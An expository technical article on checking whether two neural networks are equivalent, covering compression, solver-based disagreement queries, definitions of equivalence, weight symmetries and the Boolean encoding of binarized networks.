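# Equivalence checking of neural networks: binarized and full-precision models

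## The question and the background it needs

Equivalence checking of neural networks means deciding whether two trained networks give the same output on every allowed input. A successful check produces either a proof that they do or an input on which they differ. The need usually arises when someone compresses a network. For example, a hospital might have an image classifier that sorts breast masses on mammograms into malignant and benign. A smaller clinic wants to use it on weak hardware, so an engineer converts the network's 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers. The owner then wants to know whether the converted network ever classifies an image differently from the original, and if so, which images.

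Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, carried out this conversion on four mammogram classifiers, each trained three times. The average accuracy of one of them, Wide ResNet-50, fell only from 69.5% to 68.5%. But an image-by-image comparison of the two versions found 211 cases out of 1,152 in which the outputs were far apart (a cosine similarity below 0.8 between the two probability vectors, which in a two-class task nearly always means opposite labels). Another classifier, ResNet-50, lost 6.5 points of accuracy but had only 123 such cases, so ranking these two networks by accuracy loss gives the wrong order for how much their answers changed.

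### Why a test set does not settle it

Accuracy counts correct answers, so it stays the same if compression makes a network get one image wrong and another right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect in language models using public item-by-item results. Of 1,707 comparisons between a model and its baseline on a task, 145 showed exactly equal accuracy, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) notes that, in the extreme case, two models with 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no task could disagree on every item. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) had already identified images on which pruned and unpruned classifiers disagree even though overall accuracy barely changes, and these images tend to be harder for people too.

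A better test is to compare the two networks' outputs directly, which doesn't require correct labels, but it only covers images that somebody has collected. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 70,000 images, 10,000 of them for testing. Each is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all. If every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, about 10²³⁶. A computer that had compared the networks on a billion images per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images.

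There is some indirect evidence that outputs can also move apart quite close to ordinary photographs. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, applied LIME to classifiers before and after compression. LIME makes many altered copies of an image, records the classifier's predictions on them, and works out from these which regions of the image matter. For EfficientNet-B0, which kept competitive accuracy at 8 bits, the maps from before and after had a correlation of only 0.228. For DenseNet161 it was 0.987. Rabbi and colleagues read the low figure as a change in the network's internal reasoning. But LIME takes in nothing except predictions, so the low figure also suggests that the predictions on the altered copies had shifted. (LIME picks its copies at random, which adds noise, though the DenseNet161 figure makes it hard to blame everything on that.)

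Nearly all of the 10²³⁶ images are static, so agreement on every one of them may not matter. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) notes that two networks are very unlikely to agree on every possible input, and that a more practical claim covers only images close to a given set of real ones. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) objects that an all-or-nothing check rejects an efficient compressed network over one bad input, however rare, and proposes certifying a stated share of the inputs instead. Both points seem fair, but a test set is still not enough, because even the slightly brighter and darker versions of a single photograph far outnumber any collection of images. How much a rare disagreement matters also depends on who chooses the inputs. A one-in-a-trillion disagreement is negligible for a stream of ordinary mammograms, but it matters when an attacker can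 search for inputs, because the attacker needs to find only one.

### Where the question comes up

Compression takes several forms. Quantization, the method in the mammogram case, stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. Pruning removes parts of the network that contribute little. Li and colleagues have vehicles and robots in mind, where memory and power are limited and a changed output can do physical damage. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the large one. In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) give distillation as one reason for checking equivalence. Another is security updates, where an engineer replaces a network with one that better withstands manipulated inputs and hopes that its other behaviour hasn't changed.

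A network may also change without its owner's consent. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) mention noise and deliberate corruption by an adversary, and ask whether the altered network is still equivalent to the original. They also consider a fixed network whose input images are transformed before classification, as software often does, for instance by rotating and blurring them. To determine whether the order of the transformations matters, one can treat "rotate, blur, classify" and "blur, rotate, classify" as two networks and check whether they are equivalent.

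A neural network in a control system may output a number instead of a label. Eleftheriadis and colleagues consider a lane-keeping assistant for a car, in which a neural network replaces a conventional controller. The network receives six numbers, including a velocity and a steering angle, and returns the steering angle that the car should adopt. They compare versions of this network from different stages of training. Anyone replacing one version with another mostly needs to know how much their steering angles can differ for the same input.

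### What a network computes

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, always forwards. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds a constant (its bias), and usually applies an activation function to the result. A very common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Training sets the weights and biases, and equivalence checking starts after training, when they no longer change. Eleftheriadis and colleagues give a miniature example with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

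h₁ = max(0, −2x₁ + x₂ + 1)  
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ + 1)  
y₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ + 2  
y₂ = −h₁ − 2h₂ + 2

For the input (0.5, 0), the hidden neurons give 0 and 1.5, and the outputs are 0.5 and −1. If the network is a classifier, these outputs are its logits, one real number per class. The argmax function returns the position of the largest logit, here the first, as the predicted label. Many classifiers also turn the logits into probabilities with softmax, a function that uses exponentials. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so a check on labels can leave it out.

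A claim of equivalence means little without an input domain, which is the set of inputs for which the claim has to hold. In the miniature, the domain is all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. For a classifier, it might be every possible image or only those near a given photograph. For the lane-keeping network, it is a range for each of the six inputs.

The networks discussed so far are full-precision, meaning that their weights and activations are floating-point numbers, which verification tools usually treat as real numbers. In a binarized neural network (BNN), almost all weights and activations are +1 or −1. A hidden neuron adds up its inputs with plus or minus signs, shifts and rescales the sum, and passes on only the sign of the result. Narodytska and colleagues point out that BNNs suit phones and embedded devices because binarization saves memory and permits fast arithmetic. Binarization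 also allows an exact translation of the whole network into a Boolean formula, which existing solvers can work on directly.

### The disagreement query

When a domain has too many inputs to test one by one, the standard way to prove two networks equivalent is to write a formula stating that their outputs differ on some input in the domain, then have a solver check whether it can be true. This formula is called the disagreement query. If the solver finds values that make it true, they include a counterexample, an actual input on which the networks disagree. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the networks are equivalent on that domain. The exact formula depends on what "differ" means for the purpose at hand, which could be different numbers, different labels, or numbers too far apart.

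The miniature network is small enough that the query can be answered by hand. Suppose someone raises the bias of the second output from 2 to 3.9. Both versions choose class 1 at the four corners of the domain, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so testing only the corners would not reveal a difference. In the original, y₁ − y₂ = 3h₁ + h₂. Since h₂ is never below 1 on this domain, the original always chooses class 1. The altered version chooses class 2 wherever 3h₁ + h₂ is less than 1.9. At (0.5, 0) the sum is 1.5, so this point is a counterexample to equivalence.

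If the bias had gone up only to 2.5, the two versions could disagree only where 3h₁ + h₂ is less than 0.5. This can't happen, again because h₂ is at least 1. That one inequality is enough to prove that the two versions give the same label on all of the infinitely many inputs. They are still not equal as functions, because their second outputs differ everywhere.

Equivalence checking comes from digital hardware design. Chip designers rewrite a circuit to make it smaller or faster, then have to show that it still computes the same function. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction, called a miter. It feeds the same inputs to both circuits and compares each pair of matching outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. An OR gate then combines the XOR outputs. The two circuits are equivalent if and only if the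 OR gate can never output 1.

Experience with hardware also suggests where the difficulty will lie. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that current tools mostly look for internal points of the two circuits that seem to carry the same signal, prove these equal one pair at a time, and merge them, which shrinks the remaining problem. This works well when the circuits resemble each other inside. A quantized network matches its original neuron by neuron, but a distilled one may have no internal resemblance to its teacher. Arithmetic, which makes up most of a neural network, can make this method fail even at modest size. Chen and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers could not prove the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers equal within 12 hours, though a specialised simulation method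 needed 4 minutes.

### The solvers

A SAT solver takes a formula over variables that can only be true or false and looks for an assignment that makes the formula true. "(p or q) and (not p or r)" is satisfiable, since it is true when p and r are true. "(p or q) and not p and not q" is unsatisfiable, because the last two conditions rule out the first. Modern solvers guess a variable's value, work out which other values that forces, and on reaching a contradiction add a condition that prevents the same mistake elsewhere in the search. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, yet solvers often handle very large formulas from real circuits. Chen and colleagues recount that SAT solvers gradually displaced decision diagrams, the main method before 2000, which ran out of memory on large arithmetic circuits.

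SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. An SMT solver accepts the same and/or/not structure as a SAT solver, but plain variables can be replaced by statements from other parts of mathematics, such as x + 3y ≤ 10 over the real numbers. A ReLU neuron with input z and output h can be written as (z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0). If the formula contains only linear inequalities, the problem is decidable and no worse than NP-complete, the same class as SAT. Albarghouthi notes that the best known methods take doubly exponential time when the formula contains polynomials, and that exponentials and similar functions make the problem undecidable. Softmax contains exponentials, which is a good reason to work with logits instead.

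Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) comes from operations research. The user states linear constraints, declares that some variables must be whole numbers, and gives a linear quantity to maximise or minimise. For a ReLU neuron, one extra variable with value 0 or 1 records whether the neuron's input is above or below zero. MILP can express mostly the same problems as SMT with linear real arithmetic, and which is faster varies from problem to problem. MILP adds optimisation, so it can find the largest possible difference between two steering angles as well as check whether the difference can exceed a given limit.

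A verifier is sound if the networks are equivalent whenever it reports that they are. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it can prove every equivalence that holds. Solving an exact encoding with SAT, SMT or MILP is sound and complete in theory, but in practice many runs hit a time limit. Approximate methods give up completeness for speed. They process a whole region of inputs at once and enclose all the possible outputs in a simple shape. The shape may also contain outputs that no input produces, so these methods can raise a false alarm or reach no verdict, but they can't miss a real disagreement.

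Even soundness depends on how a verifier models arithmetic. Deployed networks compute with floating-point or integer numbers, but most verifiers reason about exact reals. A bit-level encoding would remove this mismatch, but Albarghouthi reports that machine arithmetic is harder to solve in practice than linear real arithmetic, so most work still uses the reals. When two logits are nearly tied, a rounding error on the device can therefore change a label that the verifier proved safe over the reals.

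## Exact equality, same label and close outputs

To search for a disagreement between two networks, f and f′, a solver needs a definition of disagreement. The usual definitions consider only inputs and outputs, so the networks can have different numbers of layers and neurons, provided that both take inputs from the same domain I and return the same number of outputs.

### Definitions

The most demanding relation is strict equivalence:

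f(x) = f′(x) for every x in I.

Eleftheriadis and colleagues and Narodytska and colleagues both use this condition. But the binarized networks of Narodytska and colleagues end with an argmax step and return a label, so for them strict equivalence only requires equal labels. For classifiers that return logits, the corresponding condition is label equivalence:

argmax f(x) = argmax f′(x) for every x in I.

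Same-label equivalence needs a rule for ties. Eleftheriadis and colleagues break ties by choosing the class listed first, while Narodytska and colleagues assume for simplicity that the outputs are strictly ordered, which rules out ties. The rule can matter in practice because two programs with identical logits and opposite tie rules would sometimes return different labels.

Label equivalence is the simplest case of what Eleftheriadis and colleagues call top-k argsort equivalence. They sort each network's outputs from largest to smallest and require the first k places to hold the same classes in the same order. The outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) agree for k = 1 but not for k = 2. A larger k suits a system that shows its user several candidates, such as the three most likely diagnoses.

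The last relation is epsilon-closeness, which Eleftheriadis and colleagues call (p, ε)-approximate equivalence:

‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ₚ < ε for every x in I.

The number p selects the norm used to measure the difference between two output vectors. With p = 1 the norm adds up the absolute differences, with p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance, and with p = ∞ it is the largest absolute difference. If ten logits are each off by 0.05, the distance is 0.5 for p = 1, about 0.16 for p = 2 and 0.05 for p = ∞, so a value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing p. The examples below use p = ∞. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) consider closeness particularly suitable for regression, where the output is a quantity such as a steering angle, and label equivalence more useful for classification.

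In mathematics, an equivalence relation is reflexive (f is related to itself), symmetric (if f is related to g, then g is related to f) and transitive (if f is related to g and g to h, then f is related to h). Strict equivalence and top-k equivalence have all three properties because each requires equality, either of the outputs or of the lists of top classes. Closeness is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. Let g be f with 0.6ε added to its first output, and h be f with 1.2ε added. Then f is ε-close to g and g is ε-close to h, but f and h are 1.2ε apart.

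Guarantees of close outputs weaken when a network is updated repeatedly. If each of twelve successive versions of a lane-keeping network stays within half a degree of the one before, the twelfth is only guaranteed to be within six degrees of the original. Label equivalence doesn't weaken in this way, so twelve successive proofs of it on the same domain also prove that the original and the twelfth version are label-equivalent on that domain.

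### Examples that separate the relations

Strict equivalence implies all the other relations. Closeness and label equivalence don't imply each other, as a two-class classifier shows. Suppose f gives the logits (2.00, 1.90) for some input, and consider three possible outputs of f′ for the same input.

| Logits of f′ | Largest difference from f | Label of f / f′ | Probability of class 1 in f / f′ |
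|---|---|---|---|
| (1.94, 1.96) | 0.06 | 1 / 2 | 52.5% / 49.5% |
| (20.0, 19.0) | 18 | 1 / 1 | 52.5% / 73.1% |
| (102.0, 101.9) | 100 | 1 / 1 | 52.5% / 52.5% |

In the first row the logits are close, but the labels differ because f was nearly undecided.

In the second row, f′ = 10f. Multiplying every logit by 10 preserves their order, so the two networks are top-k equivalent for every k, on any domain. But their logits and probabilities are far apart. The change from 52.5% to 73.1% would matter to someone who acts only on confident predictions, which is one reason for the separate notion of confidence-based equivalence.

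The third row comes from f′ = f + 100. Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding 100 to every logit multiplies both by e¹⁰⁰, which cancels, so the probabilities are identical even though every logit differs by 100. In general, two networks give the same probabilities exactly when the differences between logits within each network are the same. A solver that can't handle exponentials can therefore check whether the probabilities are equal by comparing these differences, which only need subtraction to compute.

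### What close logits guarantee

Closeness does settle the label when the original network has a clear favourite. Suppose that every logit of f′ differs from the matching logit of f by less than ε, and that in f the logit of class t leads every other logit by at least 2ε. Then for any other class j

f′ₜ > fₜ − ε ≥ fⱼ + ε > f′ⱼ,

so class t is also on top in f′. The factor 2 is necessary, because each of two competing logits can move towards the other by almost ε. In the first row of the table the logits moved by 0.06, so a lead of 0.12 or less wasn't safe, and the actual lead was 0.10.

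An engineer who has proved closeness with ε = 0.05 can therefore run only the original network on an image and, if the lead is at least 0.1, know the compressed network's label too. But this method can't prove label equivalence across a connected region where the original network assigns two different labels. Because a ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, the top two logits must be tied somewhere in that region. The lead is zero at the tie, so however small ε is, the method can't cover some inputs near it.

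There is a similar guarantee for probabilities. Suppose that no logit moves by more than ε. Write pᵢ for the probability that f gives to class i, and S for the sum of the exponentials of its logits, with p′ᵢ and S′ for the same quantities in f′. Then

p′ᵢ / pᵢ = e^(f′ᵢ − fᵢ) × S / S′.

The first factor lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, and so does the second, because every term of the sum changes by a factor in that range. Each probability therefore changes by a factor between e^(−2ε) and e^(2ε), or between about 0.905 and 1.105 for ε = 0.05.

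For a probability of 90%, this bound allows anything from 81.4% to 99.5%, which is looser than necessary. By the same argument, the odds, pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ), also change by a factor between e^(−2ε) and e^(2ε). Odds of 9 to 1 therefore stay between 8.14 and 9.95 to 1, which keeps the probability between 89.1% and 90.9%. For unlikely classes the two bounds are nearly the same, and both allow 1% to become about 1.1%. Close probabilities don't guarantee close outputs, since f and f + 100 give the same probabilities.

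### Different weights, same function

Two networks with the same architecture and the same weights are strictly equivalent, but different weights don't rule out equivalence. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that two networks can compute the same function with different architectures, as may happen after pruning, or with the same architecture and different weights.

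The simplest way to change the weights without changing the function is to reorder the neurons in a hidden layer and move their incoming and outgoing weights with them. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders. The function stays exactly the same in real arithmetic, though on a device, adding the terms in a different order can change the last digits of the output.

ReLU networks also allow rescaling. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c doesn't change the output. In the miniature network of Eleftheriadis and colleagues, the first hidden neuron is h₁ = max(0, −2x₁ + x₂ + 1), and it enters the two outputs with weights 2 and −1. Rescaling it with c = 10 gives max(0, −20x₁ + 10x₂ + 10), with outgoing weights 0.2 and −0.1. The network's outputs stay the same for every input, although one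 incoming weight has changed by 18.

The weights in a binarized network can't be rescaled, since they must be +1 or −1, but their signs can be flipped. In an example by Narodytska and colleagues, a neuron with two inputs simplifies to sign(0.06(x₁ − x₂) + 0.076), which is −1 only when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1. Flipping the signs of both incoming weights and all the constant terms gives sign(−0.06(x₁ − x₂) − 0.076), which always has the opposite value. If the next layer's weights for this neuron are also flipped, the two changes cancel. This could fail only if the number inside the sign function were exactly zero, because sign(0) is defined as +1 and negating zero gives zero. In this example the number can only be 0.196, 0.076 or −0.044. For a neuron where it can be zero, slightly increasing the original constant term avoids the problem without changing any output, because the weighted sum of the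 inputs takes only finitely many values.

Mathematicians have also studied how far a network's function determines its weights. If two ReLU networks with the same function could differ only by reordering and rescaling, a checker could undo both and compare the weights. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) recounts a similar theorem for networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function. Under a few mild conditions, two tanh networks with the same function have the same architecture and the same weights, apart from reordering and sign flips.

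ReLU networks are more complicated, because a ReLU neuron outputs zero for some inputs, and its weights have no effect on those inputs. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes several consequences. A neuron may never be active, in which case small changes to its weights don't affect the network's output. Two neurons in successive layers may never be active at the same time, and then the weight between them can usually vary freely. A later layer may also output zero for inputs that an earlier layer distinguished, so the distinction is lost.

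Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common such extra freedom is by drawing 5,000 random settings of the weights for each of several small architectures and counting the independent ways in which small weight changes could alter the function. Among four-layer networks, 25% of those of width 5 and 66% of those of width 15 reached the maximum possible count, which suggests that they had no extra freedom. Among six-layer networks, the shares were 1% and 5%. The method can undercount, so the true shares may be higher, and none of these networks had been trained. Still, the steep fall with depth is a reason to doubt that deep networks can be checked by matching their weights.

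In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least 2 has some weight settings that the function determines uniquely, up to reordering and rescaling. These settings form an open set, so sufficiently small changes to the weights preserve this property. But "most" in the title refers to architectures, and the theorem doesn't establish what share of a given architecture's weight settings have the property. Grillo and Montúfar also constructed networks from which no neuron can be removed but whose weights can still vary continuously without changing the function, so pruning superfluous neurons isn't enough to make the weights unique.

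The theory does lead to an equivalence check for one class of networks with two hidden layers, called bottleneck architectures. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes all the weight settings that give the same function in this class, and uses the description to build an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether two settings are strictly equivalent. The algorithm works for generic weights, meaning weights without special coincidences. The paper's conditions exclude even a single zero weight between two hidden neurons, and pruning individual weights creates many such zeros. The paper also gives networks in which the function of each pair of consecutive layers determines that pair's weights, but the function of the whole network doesn't determine all the weights. Comparing two networks layer by layer can therefore miss an equivalence.

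### The domain

All these results weaken when the inputs are restricted, because fewer inputs give less information about the weights. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) studies the extreme case in which only finitely many inputs are available. More pairs of networks count as equivalent on a smaller domain.

In the miniature network, the second hidden neuron, h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ + 1), never falls below 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Deleting its ReLU therefore gives a network that is strictly equivalent to the original on that domain. At the input (−2, 0), however, the original gives h₂ = 0 and the simplified network gives −1, so the two are not strictly equivalent on all pairs of real numbers.

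Closeness hardly makes sense without a bounded domain. If compression turns a single-neuron network, max(0, x), into max(0, 1.001x), the outputs differ by 0.001x for positive x. This is tiny for ordinary inputs but exceeds any ε if x is large enough. The difference between any two ReLU networks consists of finitely many linear pieces, so on an unbounded domain it either levels off in every direction or grows without limit. Rounding the weights almost always makes it grow without limit.

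Label equivalence also depends on whether the inputs vary continuously. If we change the second output bias of the altered miniature from 3.9 to 3.91, the logits change by at most 0.01. The first network chooses class 2 wherever 3h₁ + h₂ is below 1.9 and the second wherever it is below 1.91, so they disagree at the input (0.905, 0), where the sum is 1.905. If the inputs could only be multiples of 0.25, the sum would be too, so it could never fall between the two thresholds and the networks would be label-equivalent.

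On a continuous domain with more than one label, two networks are label-equivalent only if their boundaries between labels coincide exactly, and compression usually moves these boundaries. Equivalence is easier to achieve on actual images, because their pixels take only 256 values. Most verifiers work over the real numbers, so their proofs also cover every actual image in the domain. Their counterexamples are less conclusive, because they may contain pixel values that no image file can, such as 103.4. The engineer then has to round the counterexample to an actual image and run both networks again.

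The formal definitions leave the choice of domain to the user. For images, Narodytska and colleagues use all vectors of whole numbers, which, read literally, includes pixel values of −7 and 3,000. Eleftheriadis and colleagues use values from 0 to 255 for images and, more generally, a box, which gives each input a lower and an upper bound. A box is easy to write down, but it lets the inputs vary independently. For the lane-keeping network, it would include a sharp steering angle at motorway speed, which the car may never encounter. If the networks disagree only on such inputs, the counterexample is correct, but the owner may not care about it. Constraints that link the inputs can exclude such combinations, if somebody knows how to specify them.

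No known formula defines what looks like a mammogram, so checks on images usually cover a neighbourhood, meaning all images that differ from a given one by at most a stated amount. If each pixel of an MNIST digit may change by up to 2 grey levels in either direction, the neighbourhood contains up to 5⁷⁸⁴ images, about 10⁵⁴⁸. But they all look like the same digit. Similarly, a proof for the neighbourhood of one mammogram gives no information about the next patient's scan. Teuber and colleagues report that an earlier tool, MILPEquiv, can instead compute the neighbourhood's size, as the largest radius around a data point within which the equivalence holds.

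A network is robust on a neighbourhood of an input if it gives the correct label throughout that neighbourhood. Two networks that are robust on the same neighbourhood are therefore label-equivalent there, so two separate robustness proofs, which existing tools can already attempt, are enough to show equivalence. But networks can also be label-equivalent without being robust, if their labels change in the same way at the same inputs, and only checking the two networks together can show this.

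## Translating a binarized network into a Boolean formula

To check two networks together, a solver needs both as constraints on the same input variables. Narodytska and colleagues obtain these constraints for BNNs by writing the network as a mixed-integer program, eliminating its real-valued variables, and turning the remaining integer program into a Boolean formula. An input and a label satisfy the formula exactly when the network gives that label to that input.

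### The parts of a binarized network

Narodytska and colleagues divide a BNN into internal blocks and one output block. An internal block receives a vector of +1s and −1s, and each of its neurons performs three operations on it:

y = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b (linear layer)  
z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ (batch normalization)  
v = +1 if z ≥ 0, and −1 otherwise (sign)

The weights a₁ to aₙ are +1 or −1, but the bias b is a real number. Batch normalization is a rescaling step that helps training. Its constants μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of y recorded during training, and training also sets the scale α and the shift γ. A BNN therefore contains real numbers, but inside an internal block they appear only between a binary input and a binary output. Convolutional layers have the same form, except that each neuron uses only a small patch of the input.

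The output block has one row of +1 and −1 weights and one bias for each class. It computes a score for each class in the same way as y above, then applies argmax instead of the sign function.

This example uses the two-input neuron from the previous section, with weights 1 and −1, b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. For the input (+1, +1), the linear layer gives y = −0.5. Batch normalization then gives z = 0.12 × (−0.4)/2 + 0.1 = 0.076, so the neuron outputs +1.

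### From real numbers to one integer

In the first stage, y and z are real-valued variables. The linear layer and batch normalization are already linear equations, so only the sign function needs extra work. The usual method is called big-M. It represents the output by a variable v that is 0 or 1 (with 0 standing for −1) and uses a constant M larger than any value z can take in either direction:

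−M(1 − v) ≤ z < Mv

If v = 1, this forces z ≥ 0, and if v = 0, it forces z < 0. MILP solvers don't accept strict inequalities, so the user has to replace z < Mv with z ≤ Mv − δ for some tiny δ, and a badly chosen δ can exclude real inputs.

The second stage removes y and z by substituting their definitions into the condition z ≥ 0. For positive α, this gives

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ −(σ/α)γ + μ − b.

Everything on the right is a constant. The left side is a sum of +1s and −1s, so it is always an integer, and an integer is at least 3.2, say, exactly when it is at least 4. Narodytska and colleagues can therefore round the right side up without changing the neuron's output for any input:

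C = ⌈−(σ/α)γ + μ − b⌉.

A single integer, C, replaces the five real-valued parameters, and the neuron outputs +1 exactly when its weighted sum is at least C. This also avoids the problem with strict inequalities, because a sum below C is at most C − 1. The argument requires binary inputs, since with real-valued inputs the sum could fall between the threshold and the next integer.

In the example, the unrounded threshold is −1.67 − 0.1 + 0.5, or about −1.27, so C = −1. The table shows the effect of changing only the bias.

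| b | Unrounded threshold | C | Output for x₁ − x₂ = −2 / 0 / 2 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.27 | −1 | −1 / +1 / +1 | x₁ or not x₂ |
| −1.0 | −0.77 | 0 | −1 / +1 / +1 | x₁ or not x₂ |
| −2.5 | 0.73 | 1 | −1 / −1 / +1 | x₁ and not x₂ |

In the formulas, "true" stands for +1 and "false" for −1. The second row has a different C from the first but computes the same function, because x₁ − x₂ can only be −2, 0 or 2, and both "at least −1" and "at least 0" are satisfied by just 0 and 2. Any bias from about −1.77 up to just below 0.23 gives this function. The third row computes a different function, whose output differs from that of the first two when the inputs are equal.

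When α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the neuron outputs +1 when the weighted sum is at most the threshold, and the threshold has to be rounded down. Narodytska and colleagues round down, but their printed formula keeps "at least". *Portfolio solver for verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Kovásznai, Gajdár and Narodytska, 2021) gives the rule with the inequality reversed.

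This can change the result. If α in the example were −0.12, z would be −0.06(x₁ − x₂) + 0.124, which is positive for all four inputs. The correct rule, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2, always holds, but the printed one, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2, holds for only one input. Anyone who reimplements the method has to work from the formulas, since Eraşcu and Postovan (2022), in *Verification of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, found no public code for the 2018 work. Their slides repeat the unreversed inequality.

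If α is 0, the weighted sum has no effect and the sign of γ fixes the output.

Some researchers stop at the integer program and hand it to an optimisation solver. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, write each neuron as two linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. For a neuron with 100 inputs, all weights +1 and C = 0, their inequalities simplify to

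50v ≤ x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ ≤ 51v + 49.

If v = 1, at least 50 inputs must be 1, and if v = 0, at most 49 can be. An integer-programming solver first drops the whole-number requirement, because the relaxed problem is much easier, and then restores it step by step. When exactly 50 inputs are 1, the neuron's true output is 1, but the relaxed inequalities allow any v from about 0.02 to 1. They barely restrict the neuron's output until the solver fixes v, and this uncertainty carries over to every later layer. According to Kim and Luedtke, big-M constraints of this kind cause the large gap between the relaxed and the true optimum, which makes the problem hard to solve.

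### From a threshold to a count

The third stage replaces arithmetic by logic. Each product aⱼxⱼ is either +1 or −1. It is +1 if the weight is +1 and xⱼ is true, or if the weight is −1 and xⱼ is false. So each input contributes one literal, meaning a variable or its negation: xⱼ for a positive weight and "not xⱼ" for a negative one. If T of these n literals are true, the weighted sum consists of T terms equal to +1 and n − T equal to −1, which add up to 2T − n. The condition 2T − n ≥ C then becomes

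T ≥ D, where D = ⌈(C + n)/2⌉.

This is a cardinality constraint, since it only requires at least D of the n literals to be true. Narodytska and colleagues derive the same D in more steps. They replace each xⱼ with 2xⱼ′ − 1, where the new variable xⱼ′ is 0 or 1, and collect the positive and negative weights separately.

In the example, the literals are x₁ and "not x₂". When C is −1 or 0, D is 1, so at least one literal must be true, which gives "x₁ or not x₂". When C is 1, D is 2, so both literals must be true, which gives "x₁ and not x₂". For negative α, the constraint is T ≤ D with D rounded down. Kovásznai and colleagues point out that "at most D of n literals are true" can be rewritten as "at least n − D of their negations are true", so the whole network needs only one kind of constraint.

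For given weights and positive α, there are only n + 2 cases for D. If D is 0 or less, the neuron always outputs +1; if D is more than n, it always outputs −1; otherwise, D is one of the numbers from 1 to n. Suppose an engineer stores the biases and batch-normalization parameters of a BNN with fewer bits but leaves the weights unchanged. Computing D for every hidden neuron before and after the change takes almost no time. If every D is unchanged and the output block is the same, the networks are strictly equivalent, and no solver is needed. If some D has changed, the networks may still be equivalent, because a change in that neuron's output may not affect the final output, or the neuron may never receive the inputs for which its output differs.

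Rounding errors on the device can still matter if z is extremely close to zero for some possible sum. Storing D in the deployed network instead of the five real-valued parameters removes this risk and makes the network faster.

### Counting with clauses

SAT solvers usually take formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause is a set of literals joined by "or". The most direct way to require at least 50 true literals out of 100 is to add a clause for every group of 51 literals, requiring at least one of them to be true. This takes about 10²⁹ clauses for a single neuron.

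Narodytska and colleagues instead use a sequential counter, a method introduced by Sinz, in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints*. It goes through the literals l₁ to lₙ one at a time and keeps a running count. The count is in unary form, with a separate Boolean variable for "at least 1 so far", "at least 2 so far" and so on up to D. Write r(i, j) for the statement that at least j of the first i literals are true. The rules are:

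r(1, 1) ⇔ l₁, and r(1, j) is false for j ≥ 2  
r(i, 1) ⇔ lᵢ or r(i − 1, 1)  
r(i, j) ⇔ (lᵢ and r(i − 1, j − 1)) or r(i − 1, j) for j ≥ 2

The last rule says that there are two ways to have at least j true literals among the first i. Either there were already j before literal i, or there were at least j − 1 and literal i is true. The neuron's output is r(n, D). For four literals and D = 2, the counter might run like this:

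| i | lᵢ | r(i, 1) | r(i, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | false |
| 2 | true | true | false |
| 3 | true | true | true |
| 4 | false | true | true |

The bottom right entry is true, so the neuron outputs +1.

For the example neuron with D = 1, the counter has two variables. The first is equivalent to x₁. The second is equivalent to "not x₂, or the first", which again gives "x₁ or not x₂".

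A counter needs n × D new variables. With 100 inputs and D = 50, that is 5,000 variables, and the rules above expand to about 20,000 clauses. Sinz's original version uses 4,950 variables and 9,949 clauses for "at most 50 of 100". It needs about half as many clauses because it enforces a condition that has to hold, so the clauses only need to work in one direction, from the literals to the count. A neuron may output either value depending on the input, so its counter has to be correct in both directions.

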